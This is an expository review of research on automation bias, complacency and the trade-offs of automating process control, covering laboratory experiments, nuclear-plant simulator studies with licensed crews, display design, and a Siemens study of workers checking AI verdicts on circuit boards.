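Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without weighing or checking other information. Complacency is the closely related habit of monitoring automation too little because it usually works. Either can lead to a commission error, in which the operator follows the machine's wrong advice.

When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students who had an aid followed it, even though they had access to the same readings as the group working by hand and had been warned to use them. In the group working by hand, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the fault correctly. The aid therefore led many students to misdiagnose a fault that almost all of them could have identified without it.

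The three aids did not differ detectably in this respect, but groups of 14 are too small to rule out a difference. Five of the 14 students followed the acting aid, which is compatible with a true rate between about 13% and 65%. Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. Wrong advice made the pilots perform worse than no advice, and their performance suffered more when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was.

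These results bear on q, the added chance that operators mishandle a failure when software carries out actions instead of only recommending them. The Berlin experiment suggests that q is above zero when operators must take manual control after a breakdown. It gives no sign that operators become more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, because half of those using the aid that only recommended actions already accepted one.

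Of the 18 students who failed to notice that the diagnosis was wrong, 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect the error. Students who caught it spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, evidently because something didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no more time than usual.

A second experiment followed this up with 88 students, all using the acting aid. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), an earlier report on the same experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey add that the students first had about four hours of practice and had to pass a 45-minute test the next day. This time the simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the experimenters asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, for one of three reasons:

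- Incomplete checking. Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Looking without seeing. Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much lower.
- Discounting. One student had seen and remembered the contradictory readings, followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason.

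Eleven people are too few to say how common each reason is. Recall is also an indirect measure of attention, and 4 of the 77 students who caught the error could not remember all the readings either. Still, a plant rule that operators must open certain trends before confirming a diagnosis would prevent the errors of the six who checked too little, but not those of the four who opened everything and took in nothing. A log showing that the operator opened the right screen is therefore weaker evidence of a check than it appears.

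### Letting trainees see the aid fail

Half of the 88 students had seen the aid give one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the other half had never seen it fail. When the aid made the critical error at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. In the groups that worked through all four blocks, students who had seen the early failure also checked more, opening 97% of the necessary readings against 92% for the others. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly over the session, but they did not check less as it recovered.

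How long the aid had worked correctly mattered less than Manzey and colleagues had expected. Some students reached the final error after 5 correct diagnoses in a row and others after 20, but the two groups' error rates hardly differed. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed it after the short run and 3 of 22 after the long one. A gradual build-up of complacency would produce the opposite pattern, though the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference.

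The benefit of seeing a failure seems narrow. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 23 students on an earlier version of the same plant, with an aid that raised alarms and recommended actions. During training, the aid twice failed to report a fault to half of the students, while the others were only told that this could happen. In the test that followed, the aid again missed a fault, and 80% of the students who had only been told about misses overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. That one miss was enough to make the two groups about equally good at spotting another missed fault a little later.

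Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 17 of the 23 students followed it, split almost evenly between the groups. Seeing the alarm fail had made students watch the plant more closely when no alarm was on, but it had not made them doubt the diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report the reverse from an earlier experiment, in which wrong diagnoses during training led students to check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to watch the plant more closely between alarms. This is sensible in a way, since a device can be good at one job and bad at another, but it means that a training course has to include a failure of each function that operators rely on.

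The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies widely even within this one laboratory. Manzey and colleagues give a range of 21% to 75% for the two experiments published in 2008, each with about two dozen students. That variation is too large for any of these percentages to serve as an estimate for a real control room.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the wider literature and were less hopeful about training. They concluded that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments with failures in training do not directly contradict this, because 2 of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail still followed it, and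 nobody tested whether the effect lasts beyond the session. Exposure to failures reduces the risk and works better than a warning, which every student in these experiments had received.

### Eighteen experiments combined

Individual experiments with a dozen people per group are bound to produce conflicting results. In 2014, two of the three Berlin researchers and two colleagues in the United States published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The simulated tasks included process control, air traffic control and drone supervision. The researchers wanted to test the routine-failure trade-off, also called the lumberjack effect after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

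Too few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysts used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual control at the bottom. They then ranked the same conditions by each outcome, such as performance or workload, and treated two conditions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant.

Kendall's tau (τ) measures how far two such rankings agree. It is based on every possible pair of conditions. C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition also ranks higher on the outcome, and D is the number in which it ranks lower. If there are N pairs in all, and T of them are tied on the outcome, then

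τ = (C − D) / √(N × (N − T))

A value of +1 means the outcome rises with every increase in automation, −1 means it falls with every increase, and 0 means it shows no consistent direction.

The 2012 experiment, one of the 18, illustrates the calculation. Its four conditions make six pairs. In normal operation, the acting aid came first, the other two aids tied, and manual control came last. That gives five pairs in agreement and one tie, so τ = 5 / √(6 × 5) = 0.91. For the return to manual control, only the three groups with aids count. The acting aid ranked below the other two, which tied, so τ = −2 / √(3 × 2) = −0.82.

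Averaged over all the experiments that measured each outcome, the results were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in normal running | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after return to manual | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |

The p value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero, in the expected direction, if automation made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the fall in workload is not significant, but the other three results are, and all three are in the direction the trade-off predicts. Eight of the nine experiments that measured both kinds of performance had a higher tau for normal running than for return to manual control.

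The benefit of automation in normal running is much better established than its drawbacks. The analysts used one-sided tests, which count only departures in the predicted direction. In a two-sided test, the p values would double, to about 0.06 for return to manual and 0.10 for situation awareness, and neither would be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The individual experiments also disagreed. For situation awareness, five found a loss with more automation, four found no relation and two found an improvement.

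The measure of situation awareness also mixed direct questions about the state of the system with commission errors, on the reasoning that someone who follows wrong advice has not understood the situation. The 2012 experiment has a τ of −0.71 on this outcome, exactly the value that results if manual control ranks first and all three aids tie. The commission errors followed this pattern. The τ therefore reflects the difference between having an aid and having none, not how much the aid did.

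Rankings also discard the size of an effect, so a saving of eight seconds counts the same as a saving of eight minutes. The meta-analysis therefore supports the claim that a trade-off exists but does not measure how steep it is, which plant managers would need to know to work out whether more automation is worthwhile.

### Where the costs begin

The analysts proposed that the drawbacks of automation rise sharply when it moves from analysing information to selecting actions. At the reactor, this is the step from "the strainer is probably blocked" to "switch to chilled water and stop the feed". In the six experiments that compared aids on either side of this boundary, the average τ was 0.68 for normal running and −0.90 for return to manual, a far steeper trade-off than in the full set. Their explanation is that people who choose an action themselves stay aware of the situation, which helps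 them when the automation breaks down.

The figure of −0.90 deserves some caution because the analysts looked for the boundary after seeing the results, and only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. Both came from the Berlin laboratory and used the life-support plant. In the 2012 experiment, students who had used the recommending aid did as well by hand afterwards as those who had used the diagnosing aid, and manual performance suffered only when the aid had carried out the actions. The other experiment, which tested students both rested and after more than 20 hours awake, compared a diagnosing aid with an acting aid and had no recommending aid in between.

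The evidence on manual skill therefore supports a boundary one step later, between recommending an action and carrying it out. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues similarly suggested that an aid that recommends actions, like one of theirs, could be a good compromise. The earlier boundary has better support where the danger is following bad advice, as with the pilots and the ice. A designer may need to respect either boundary, depending on whether the main risk at the plant is an operator who cannot take over or one who agrees too readily.

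The result of one experiment on an earlier version of the plant does not fit the trade-off well. Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, found that operators whose aid carried out the recovery automatically used the time saved to assess the fault. They concluded that improving poor situation awareness does not necessarily require less automation. Operators who do not have to carry out the recovery themselves can give more attention to understanding the situation, provided the display lets them gather information efficiently.

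The design of the aids may partly explain the difference. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, the most automated aid acted unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. Operators could not speed it up by agreeing quickly, so they had time to look at the readings. The acting aid of 2012 acted as soon as the student clicked, and students clicked early. Manzey and colleagues also note strong practice effects in the older experiment. Its findings on manual performance are less clear, because they write in one place that the most automated aid led to better performance after a breakdown, and in another that the effects were comparable to their own. The more useful finding, about checking, suggests that a short compulsory pause before an automatic action might improve an operator's understanding more than removing the action would, at least where the process can wait.

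### Students and operators

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, and only three used experts. The expert studies did not show a different pattern, but a difference would be hard to detect with so few studies. Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off holds for professional crews, and full-scope simulators are the place to test it.

The students in the 2012 experiment resembled operators in that they were training as engineers and had learned the plant well enough to diagnose more than 80% of its faults unaided. Unlike operators in a control room, they worked alone, for a fee of €70, and with nothing real at risk. A fault occurred about every seven minutes, whereas an operator may wait years for a particular one. The students also encountered the aid's error within a day of first using it, rather than after a decade in which it had worked well.

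These differences could bias the results in either direction. In a working plant, a colleague might catch a wrong diagnosis, or an experienced operator might immediately find it implausible. But years of correct diagnoses could also reduce attention far more than 18 of them, and manual skills have much longer to fade. Manzey and colleagues think their weak return-to-manual effects may understate the problem in practice. The percentages should therefore not be applied to working plants. Such trials do establish that an aid can cause errors that people would not make without it, and that a person can open the right reading and still miss what it shows. Click records from a working plant could not prove that an aid causes errors, since nobody would know what the same operators would have done without it.

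Skill loss is the effect that a two-day trial is least able to measure. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) trained 25 people extensively on a complex control task, tested them, and retested 17 of them after eight months without practice. Performance did not drop in general, although the researchers had expected it to. On complex faults, though, people concentrated more on the main control task, apparently at the expense of their other tasks.

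This result counts against the assumption that an unused skill always fades within months. It does not refute Bainbridge, who was writing about operators who watch automation for years, and about fine process control as much as fault diagnosis. Eight of the original participants did not take the second test, and if they were the ones who had forgotten most, the result would overstate how well the skill was retained. The experiment gives plants little guidance on how often operators need refresher training, but it is a reason to test operators' skills before assuming they have lost them.

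### Automation that changes its share of the work

If a fixed degree of automation leaves people out of practice or inattentive, an alternative is adaptive automation, which changes its share of the work during operation. At the reactor, the software might normally adjust the water valve but hand it to the operator for ten minutes each shift, or take over the feed pump when an alarm flood begins. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which presents a computer model of human monitoring, lists periodically returning control to the operator among the established ways to prevent complacency.

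Designers have to settle what triggers a change in automation and who decides on it. The trigger can be an event (such as an alarm), the operator's state (such as a measure of workload), or a drop in the operator's performance. In one variant, adaptable automation, the operator makes the change.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) describes experiments by Jürgen Sauer and others in which people under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident when they could change the automation themselves. Automation that stepped in when their performance dropped sometimes increased their workload, fatigue and anxiety. Being relieved of a task just after making a mistake can feel like a reprimand. Under low stress, the researchers found no clear benefit of one arrangement over another for the main task. The book also describes an experiment by de Visser and Parasuraman in which people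 supervising robots had a lower workload with adaptive help than with fixed help or none, and came to trust the robots more.

Johnson also combined 35 studies published since 2000 in a meta-analysis. It expresses results as Hedges' g, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread within a group, with a small correction for sample size. The approximate values in favour of adaptive automation were:

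- 0.35 for task performance (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60)
- 0.30 for safety and the handling of failures (0.05 to 0.55)
- 0.50 for reduced workload (0.25 to 0.75)
- 0.40 for trust, with a wider interval that the paper does not state

If scores are normally distributed, a g of 0.35 means that the average person with adaptive automation does better than about 64% of people without it. That would be a worthwhile gain, and the value for safety suggests that varying the automation can reduce the trade-off found in 2014.

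However, Johnson reports too little detail for readers to rely on these figures. Johnson does not list the 35 studies, so nobody can check the selection or repeat the calculation. The results also omit the statistics, promised in the method section, on how much the studies disagree. Johnson writes that triggers based on the operator's state produced the largest gains and those based on performance the smallest, but gives no numbers. The comparison group also mixes fixed automation with manual control. An advantage over manual control may only show that automation helps, while anyone running a plant that already has fixed automation needs to know whether varying it would help more.

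The largest gap is that none of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Only two had them do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed support, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive support. Johnson nevertheless credits well-designed adaptive automation with "safeguarding skills" in the conclusion. Handing control back to operators may well keep them in practice, which is one of the main reasons for doing it, but these studies offer almost no evidence that it does.

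## Simulator studies with professional operators

Most of the evidence for the routine-failure trade-off comes from students who ran a small simulated plant for a few hours. Full-scope simulators allow a more realistic test. Professional crews train and take exams in these replica control rooms, which are driven by a model of the whole plant. Many of the relevant experiments took place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, an international research programme that invites licensed nuclear operators to run simulated versions of real plants.

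### A relief valve that sticks open

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tests the trade-off using a Halden experiment with eight licensed three-person crews. The article first appeared online in 2019, but the experiment dates from 2002 and was not designed to test the trade-off.

The crews worked with a computerised procedure system, which shows the plant's written instructions on a screen. More automated versions can also look up the readings a step calls for or carry out the step. Each crew worked once by hand and once at each of three degrees of automation.

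The session began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, lasting about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 small pilot valves and checked that the relief valves they control had closed again. One pilot valve failed, so its relief valve stayed open, and the procedure system stopped because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew could fix this by closing the block valve paired with the stuck valve. Later, a disturbance such as a steam leak triggered the relief system, and an automatic reactor shutdown then triggered it again. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to keep the reactor from losing coolant and cooling too fast. The experimenters randomly assigned four versions of the scenario, each with a different stuck valve and a different disturbance, to the four conditions.

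The researchers measured response time and workload, and scored the crews' work with a method from Halden. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes this method in detail. Before the session, process experts list what a good crew would do. During the session, an expert watches and awards up to three points for each item. To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked the operators afterwards to rate how important each of eight process parameters had been, and counted how often their ratings agreed with the experts'.

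Response time, task scores and workload did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex plants.

### Five objections

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four had also written the 2014 meta-analysis, so they were defending their own result. The group claimed only that this experiment could not rule out the trade-off, not that the trade-off holds in real control rooms.

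Their main objection is that only the plant failed, not the aid. They argue that in a proper test, the procedure system would have become unavailable, suggested a wrong step or failed to report a problem. A working aid could well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and a more automated one could help more. They are right about wrong advice. The crews never received any, so the experiment provides no evidence about commission errors. The objection is weaker for manual takeover. The automation stopped partway through its task and the crew had to continue by hand, which is one of the ordinary ways automation reaches its limits. Similarly, the temperature loop at the reactor reaches its limit when its valve is fully open, even though the controller is not broken.

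Jamieson and Skraaning seem to have been unsure themselves how to classify the task. They listed the result under routine performance in a table in their earlier reply to Kaber, but in the published article they treated the same experiment as a test of performance under failure.

The objection to the awareness measure is valid, because the questionnaire asked only whether the position of a valve mattered, and an operator can know that without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues add that the ratings partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. In the measure's defence, process control has no generally accepted alternative, and the critics seem to apply their standard inconsistently, since the 2014 meta-analysis itself counted commission errors as a sign of poor awareness. Neither point makes the questionnaire a better measure, so the reported gain in awareness is best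 set aside.

The operators' own ratings also point the other way. With more automation, they reported more difficulty in working with the system and in staying involved in the task. Wickens and colleagues complain that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight, and the size of the effects supports them. The common measure here is partial eta squared, the share of the variation that the conditions account for once other known sources, such as stable differences between people, have been removed. Jamieson and Skraaning give 0.30 for awareness, but that figure comes from a test for a steady rise across the four conditions. For the overall difference, it can be calculated from the F statistic in their conference slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*:

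F × 3 / (F × 3 + 63) = 2.68 × 3 / (2.68 × 3 + 63) = 0.11

On the same basis, the slides give 0.20 for the ratings of being out of the loop and 0.41 for cooperation with the automation. The complaints therefore showed a stronger effect than the gain in awareness. They may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the system, and operators who feel out of the loop do not necessarily perform badly. But the finding that workload did not change also rests on operators' ratings, so it is hard to accept that finding and discount the complaints.

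The fourth objection, that eight crews are too few, is correct for the original analysis. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its typical spread from crew to crew. Detecting a modest difference of 0.35 times that spread would take about 66 crews. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two further scenarios in the same series. They again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and they put the statistical power of the larger analysis at 94%. This makes a large loss less likely, but how small a loss it rules out depends on the effect size used to calculate that power. A confidence interval for the difference would have been more useful to a plant.

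Finally, the experiment did not measure routine performance, a limitation stated in the original article. It therefore did not test the whole trade-off, because half of the trade-off is a gain in normal operation. A narrower result still matters: when a plant fault stalled a procedure system, licensed crews showed no detectable loss from having used more automation.

### What counts as a failure of automation

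The argument about the stuck valve widened into one about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers define the term so narrowly or so broadly that nobody can tell which failures would test a prediction. After examining three aviation incidents, they propose a classification with three main groups.

An elementary failure is a breakdown in the automation itself, such as the reactor's temperature controller losing power. In a systemic failure, the automation runs as programmed but something around it goes wrong, such as a sensor giving a false reading. An interaction breakdown comes from how the automation interacts with people, for instance when it switches to a mode the operator cannot see. The clogged strainer is a systemic failure because the loop compensates for the failing component and so hides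 the problem.

Most laboratory experiments use simple failures. In the Berlin experiments, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the students could not have predicted this from the state of the plant. Operators at work can learn when their automation is likely to fail, for example during start-up or after maintenance, and watch it more closely then. When failures are random, participants can learn only how often they occur. Such experiments may therefore overstate the danger for experienced operators. However, a fault that the automation hides could be harder to notice than one that stops it.

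Fifteen commentaries followed. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offered a complementary classification and pointed out that operators see any loss of automated support as an automation failure, whatever the cause. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discussed the limits of the concept when people define the system more broadly. If the system includes training, staffing and company policy, almost any bad outcome counts as an automation failure, and the term stops being useful for designing experiments.

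The operator's viewpoint seems the better guide to the original dispute. A crew that has to finish a procedure by hand faces much the same job whether the software crashed or a valve blocked its next step. Wrong advice is a different problem, because the crew gets no signal to take over. Results for stalled automation should therefore not be used as evidence that crews can cope with misleading automation. Nobody has yet shown how much crews' performance differs between the three groups of failure, and by 2024 Halden researchers had begun simulator experiments on systemic failures to find out.

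### Other experiments on the amount of automation

The slides by Jamieson and Skraaning describe three more experiments, none of which found the expected losses. One, also from 2002, used a simulator of the French utility EDF and, unlike the eight-crew experiment, measured routine performance. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient (p < 0.014) but had no significant effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. This suggests a benefit without a drawback, but it is weak evidence about operators because the participants were mostly engineers, although a table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators. They also worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

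In 2009, crews at Halden supervised automation that took a plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and helped when something failed. The researchers searched the performance data, video recordings and interviews for moments when a crew had lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these, the researchers concluded that crews had not lost track of the plant in the way predicted for highly automated plants. The study did not include a less automated condition for comparison, so it was a weak test of that prediction.

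The third experiment, from 1998, raises doubts about the idea of a degree of automation. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the sorting by counting how many controllers, protections and automatic programs had been active in each scenario, and for how long. Almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. In their reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning describe a similar problem in aviation. A US working group found that several airlines had set fixed levels of automation for their pilots and then dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that do not fit a single scale. A designer can still compare two versions of one procedure system, but comparing whole plants by their degree of automation is much more doubtful.

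The reply to Kaber also finds little sign of the trade-off in the four studies in the 2014 meta-analysis that did not use students. Most of their correlations are zero, but this mostly reflects a lack of data. The meta-analysis counted non-significant differences as ties, so a very small study tends to get a zero whether or not there is an effect. One of the four had six participants, and another had three in each condition. Only one of the four measured performance after a return to manual control.

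*Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman, 2015), a study for the US Department of Energy, summarises two experiments at Idaho National Laboratory in which people new to nuclear work used a simplified simulation of a process modelled loosely on nuclear plants. The second experiment did show the trade-off, as more automation improved performance in normal running but worsened both performance and situation awareness under faults. Participants who could choose which tasks to delegate did better in normal running than those with a fixed, intermediate amount of automation, but no better under faults, which is a further reason for caution about adaptable automation as a cure.

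The contrast with Halden may mean that expertise protects operators, but the Idaho participants also ran a simpler plant, worked without a crew and had to cope with failures of the automation itself. Any of these differences could explain the result. Oxstrand and colleagues called for experiments in a realistic setting with experienced operators.

*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compared two intermediate degrees of automation in simulated emergencies. Participants acted as reactor operators in a crew of three. In one condition, the software carried out a step after the operator agreed. In the other, it went ahead unless the operator objected. The second arrangement sped up some responses but did not consistently reduce workload. It sometimes increased workload and the feeling of time pressure, particularly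 for the simpler tasks. This may be because people still want to check each step, and the software now limits the time they have to do so.

Participants who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and more variable performance. Average trust did not differ between the two conditions. A plant that plans to drop the confirmation click to reduce its operators' workload should measure that workload first.

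### Realism or numbers

Simulator studies with professional crews have advantages that student experiments cannot match, because the operators know the plant, use real procedures and divide the work as they would on shift. Problems also accumulate as they would in a real plant. At Halden, some crews never worked out that they should close the block valve, and others were slow to do so because they were dealing with a new disturbance.

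The same realism makes small effects hard to detect. Crews can reach a good outcome in many ways, and scenarios differ in difficulty, so scores vary widely for reasons unrelated to the automation. Testing more crews would help, but there are few licensed operators and plants need them at work. *Novices as models of expert operators*, a paper on the NRC's programme, gives operators' limited availability as the reason for using college students, who work with simplified versions of the tasks and control panels. Watkins and colleagues report that earlier tests in the programme found similar workload in students and former operators on tasks that follow simple rules.

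Students can reasonably stand in for professional operators on tasks such as checking a reading against a limit. But a plant most needs its operators when a fault occurs that no procedure covers, and students are poor substitutes there because diagnosing such a fault depends on knowledge that takes years to acquire.

Even a full-scope simulator cannot reproduce years of uneventful operation. Crews arrive expecting a fault, and one occurs within the hour, so these experiments cannot settle Bainbridge's argument about the gradual loss of skill.

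### Showing what the automation is doing

If less automation is not clearly safer for professional crews, designers can instead make the automation easier to follow. Transparency is the degree to which a display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe argue in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020) that nuclear plants will benefit from more automation only if operators can understand and predict it, and plant owners and regulators can trace its behaviour after a failure.

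Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three full-scope experiments with licensed crews. The first two dealt with the many small automatic devices that act on single parts of a plant. Besides controllers like the one in the temperature loop, these were:

- interlocks, which block an action in a dangerous situation
- limitations and protections, which stop values from passing an operating limit or a safety limit
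- programs, which switch groups of components on or off in sequence

Operators often cannot see these devices at work. A pump may fail to start because it is broken or because an interlock is blocking it, and the two cases call for different responses. In both experiments, the crews performed better when the displays showed what the devices were doing. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of such research, lists faster responses among the benefits of transparency at this level.

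The third experiment did not repeat the success. In it, the automation carried out whole procedures, and separate displays showed its activity as if it were another member of the crew. Skraaning and Jamieson advise against assuming that the principle extends to this kind of automation. Later authors have not always distinguished this result from the earlier ones. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites the Halden work among studies with experts that generally support transparency, but that description fits only the first two experiments.

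The experiments differed in more than one respect, so the reason for the failure is uncertain. One plausible explanation is where the information appeared. A "blocked by interlock" mark beside a pump gives operators information they are already looking for about that pump. A separate window on a software agent's activity is one more thing to watch, and operators still have to work out what it means for the plant. If this is right, a warning next to the reactor's water valve that the loop has opened it from 40% to 75% to hold the temperature would be more helpful than a running commentary by the control software elsewhere on the screen. Nobody has tested the explanation directly. It matters for new AI assistants because they usually resemble the agent more than the interlock.

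### Ecological interface design

Ecological interface design shows the physical limits and relations of a process, so that operators can see a fault as a broken relation. Unlike transparency, which concerns the automation, this method concerns the plant. A conventional control-room screen is a mimic display, a diagram of pipes and vessels with a reading beside each. Operators must work out for themselves whether the readings fit together. An ecological display also shows balances, such as the mass entering and leaving a vessel or the heat that one fluid loses and another gains. The bars for a filling tank in Müller's lecture slides are a small example.

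Designers analyse what the plant has to achieve and which physical laws constrain it before they choose the graphics. This approach is most promising for faults that nobody foresaw, since even an unanticipated leak upsets the mass balance.

Jamieson tested the method in 2007 with professional petrochemical operators in a full-scope simulator. According to Lau and colleagues, the results were consistent with many of the benefits found in laboratories, and this was the most realistic test of the method at the time. The test did not show whether the benefits would carry over to nuclear plants.

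Lau and colleagues tested six licensed crews in a simulator of their own boiling water reactor plant. They compared three sets of displays. The traditional set reproduced the plant's old wall panels on screen, the advanced set added some graphics and small trend charts, and the ecological set followed the new method. The new displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern the six turbine operators. After six hours of training and a refresher the next day, each crew worked through six scenarios. Plant procedures covered the faults in only three of them. The researchers scored the period before the first alarm, usually five to ten minutes, separately from the 30 to 40 minutes that followed.

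The ecological displays had a marked advantage in one of the four situations, detecting an unforeseen fault before the first alarm:

| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault covered by procedures | No notable difference | No notable difference |
| Fault not covered by procedures | Ecological displays better | No notable difference |

This result only partly supported the theory, which had predicted an advantage in dealing with unforeseen faults as well as in detecting them. Averaged over all four situations, the type of display made no significant difference (p = 0.41). The evidence for the advantage is that the effect of the display depended on both the kind of fault and the phase (p = 0.02). This interaction accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. In the situation where the display made a difference, each display had only six scores, one per operator.

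Lau and colleagues also adjusted the scores for workload, to isolate how much the displays helped with problem solving. This adjustment is open to question because both newer sets of displays seemed to reduce workload compared with the traditional set. If a display helps operators partly by reducing their workload, the adjustment removes some of the benefit that a plant would get. The results for situation awareness, which Burns and colleagues published in 2008, come from the same six crews, so the two papers are not independent confirmations.

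The alarm displays were identical in all three sets, and every operator knows something is wrong once an alarm has sounded, which may explain why the ecological displays gave no advantage after that point. They seem to have helped earlier, while a fault was developing but no alarm had sounded. In the reactor example, this is when the water valve is still slowly opening.

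## Experiments with AI advice that can be wrong

An AI adviser learns from data, unlike the computerised procedures at Halden, which follow steps that engineers wrote down. Plants that use such an adviser usually expect a person to check its recommendations. Experiments in an electronics factory, on a simulated chemical plant and in many other settings have begun to show when that check improves or worsens the result.

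### How learned advice differs from a written rule

An engineer can read the rule behind the reactor's blocked-strainer message and work out which faults it will miss, and an operator can check the message against two readings, the water flow and the valve opening. A machine-learning model has no such written rule. Its developers feed it thousands of past cases, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the known ones. There may be millions of these numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them which cases the model will get wrong.

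Developers also tend to assume that the plant will keep producing the kind of data they used for training. In *Managing human-AI collaborations within Industry 5.0 scenarios via knowledge graphs*, Krause, Paulheim and colleagues (2024) point out that this assumption often fails in manufacturing, and that the change may not be obvious. A new raw material, a replacement sensor or a dirty camera lens could change the data. The model still produces an answer in the usual form, so the operator gets no warning of the mismatch.

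Many models output only a score, without a reason for their advice. Explainable AI methods add a reason, such as a heatmap that colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the score. A language model can write a fluent explanation for any answer, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached that answer, so a wrong diagnosis can still sound convincing.

### When checking improves the result

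Suppose an AI adviser judges whether parts are good or defective and is right 95% of the time. An inspector checks every verdict, catches a share c of the wrong ones and wrongly rejects a share f of the right ones. Together they are right in this share of cases:

0.95 × (1 − f) + 0.05 × c

When the adviser is right 95% of the time, an inspector improves accuracy only if c, the share of wrong verdicts the inspector catches, is more than 19 times f, the share of right verdicts the inspector rejects (0.05c > 0.95f). An inspector who catches half of the wrong verdicts (c = 0.5) and rejects only 4% of the right ones (f = 0.04) lowers accuracy from 95% to 93.7% (0.912 + 0.025). In 1,000 parts, this inspector corrects 25 of the adviser's 50 errors but adds 38 new ones.

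The calculation assumes only two possible verdicts, so rejecting one means choosing the other. With several possible diagnoses, an operator may rightly reject "blocked strainer" but then wrongly choose "stuck valve", so c should count only the cases in which the operator also finds the right answer. The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If accepting a wrong verdict does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as overturning a right one, the inspector in the example is worth having after all.

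The threshold rises quickly as the adviser improves. If the adviser is right 99% of the time, c must be more than 99 times f, so an inspector who catches half of the errors must overturn fewer than about one in 200 right verdicts to improve on it. Automation bias makes this harder because it lowers c. Telling people to be more suspicious may not help, since suspicion can raise both c and f. Bainbridge doubted that people can usefully monitor a computer that decides better than they do, and that doubt therefore applies even to inspectors who pay attention.

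### Inspecting circuit boards at Siemens

A factory experiment supplies real values for c and f. In the summer of 2021, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested workers at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 2024). The analysis covers 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Each had 35 minutes to judge the same 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing component.

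All participants saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. Both groups saw the same scores, so any difference between the groups beyond chance came from the heatmap.

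| | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Wrong advice overruled (c) | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Right advice overruled (f) | 6.5% | 1.4% | |

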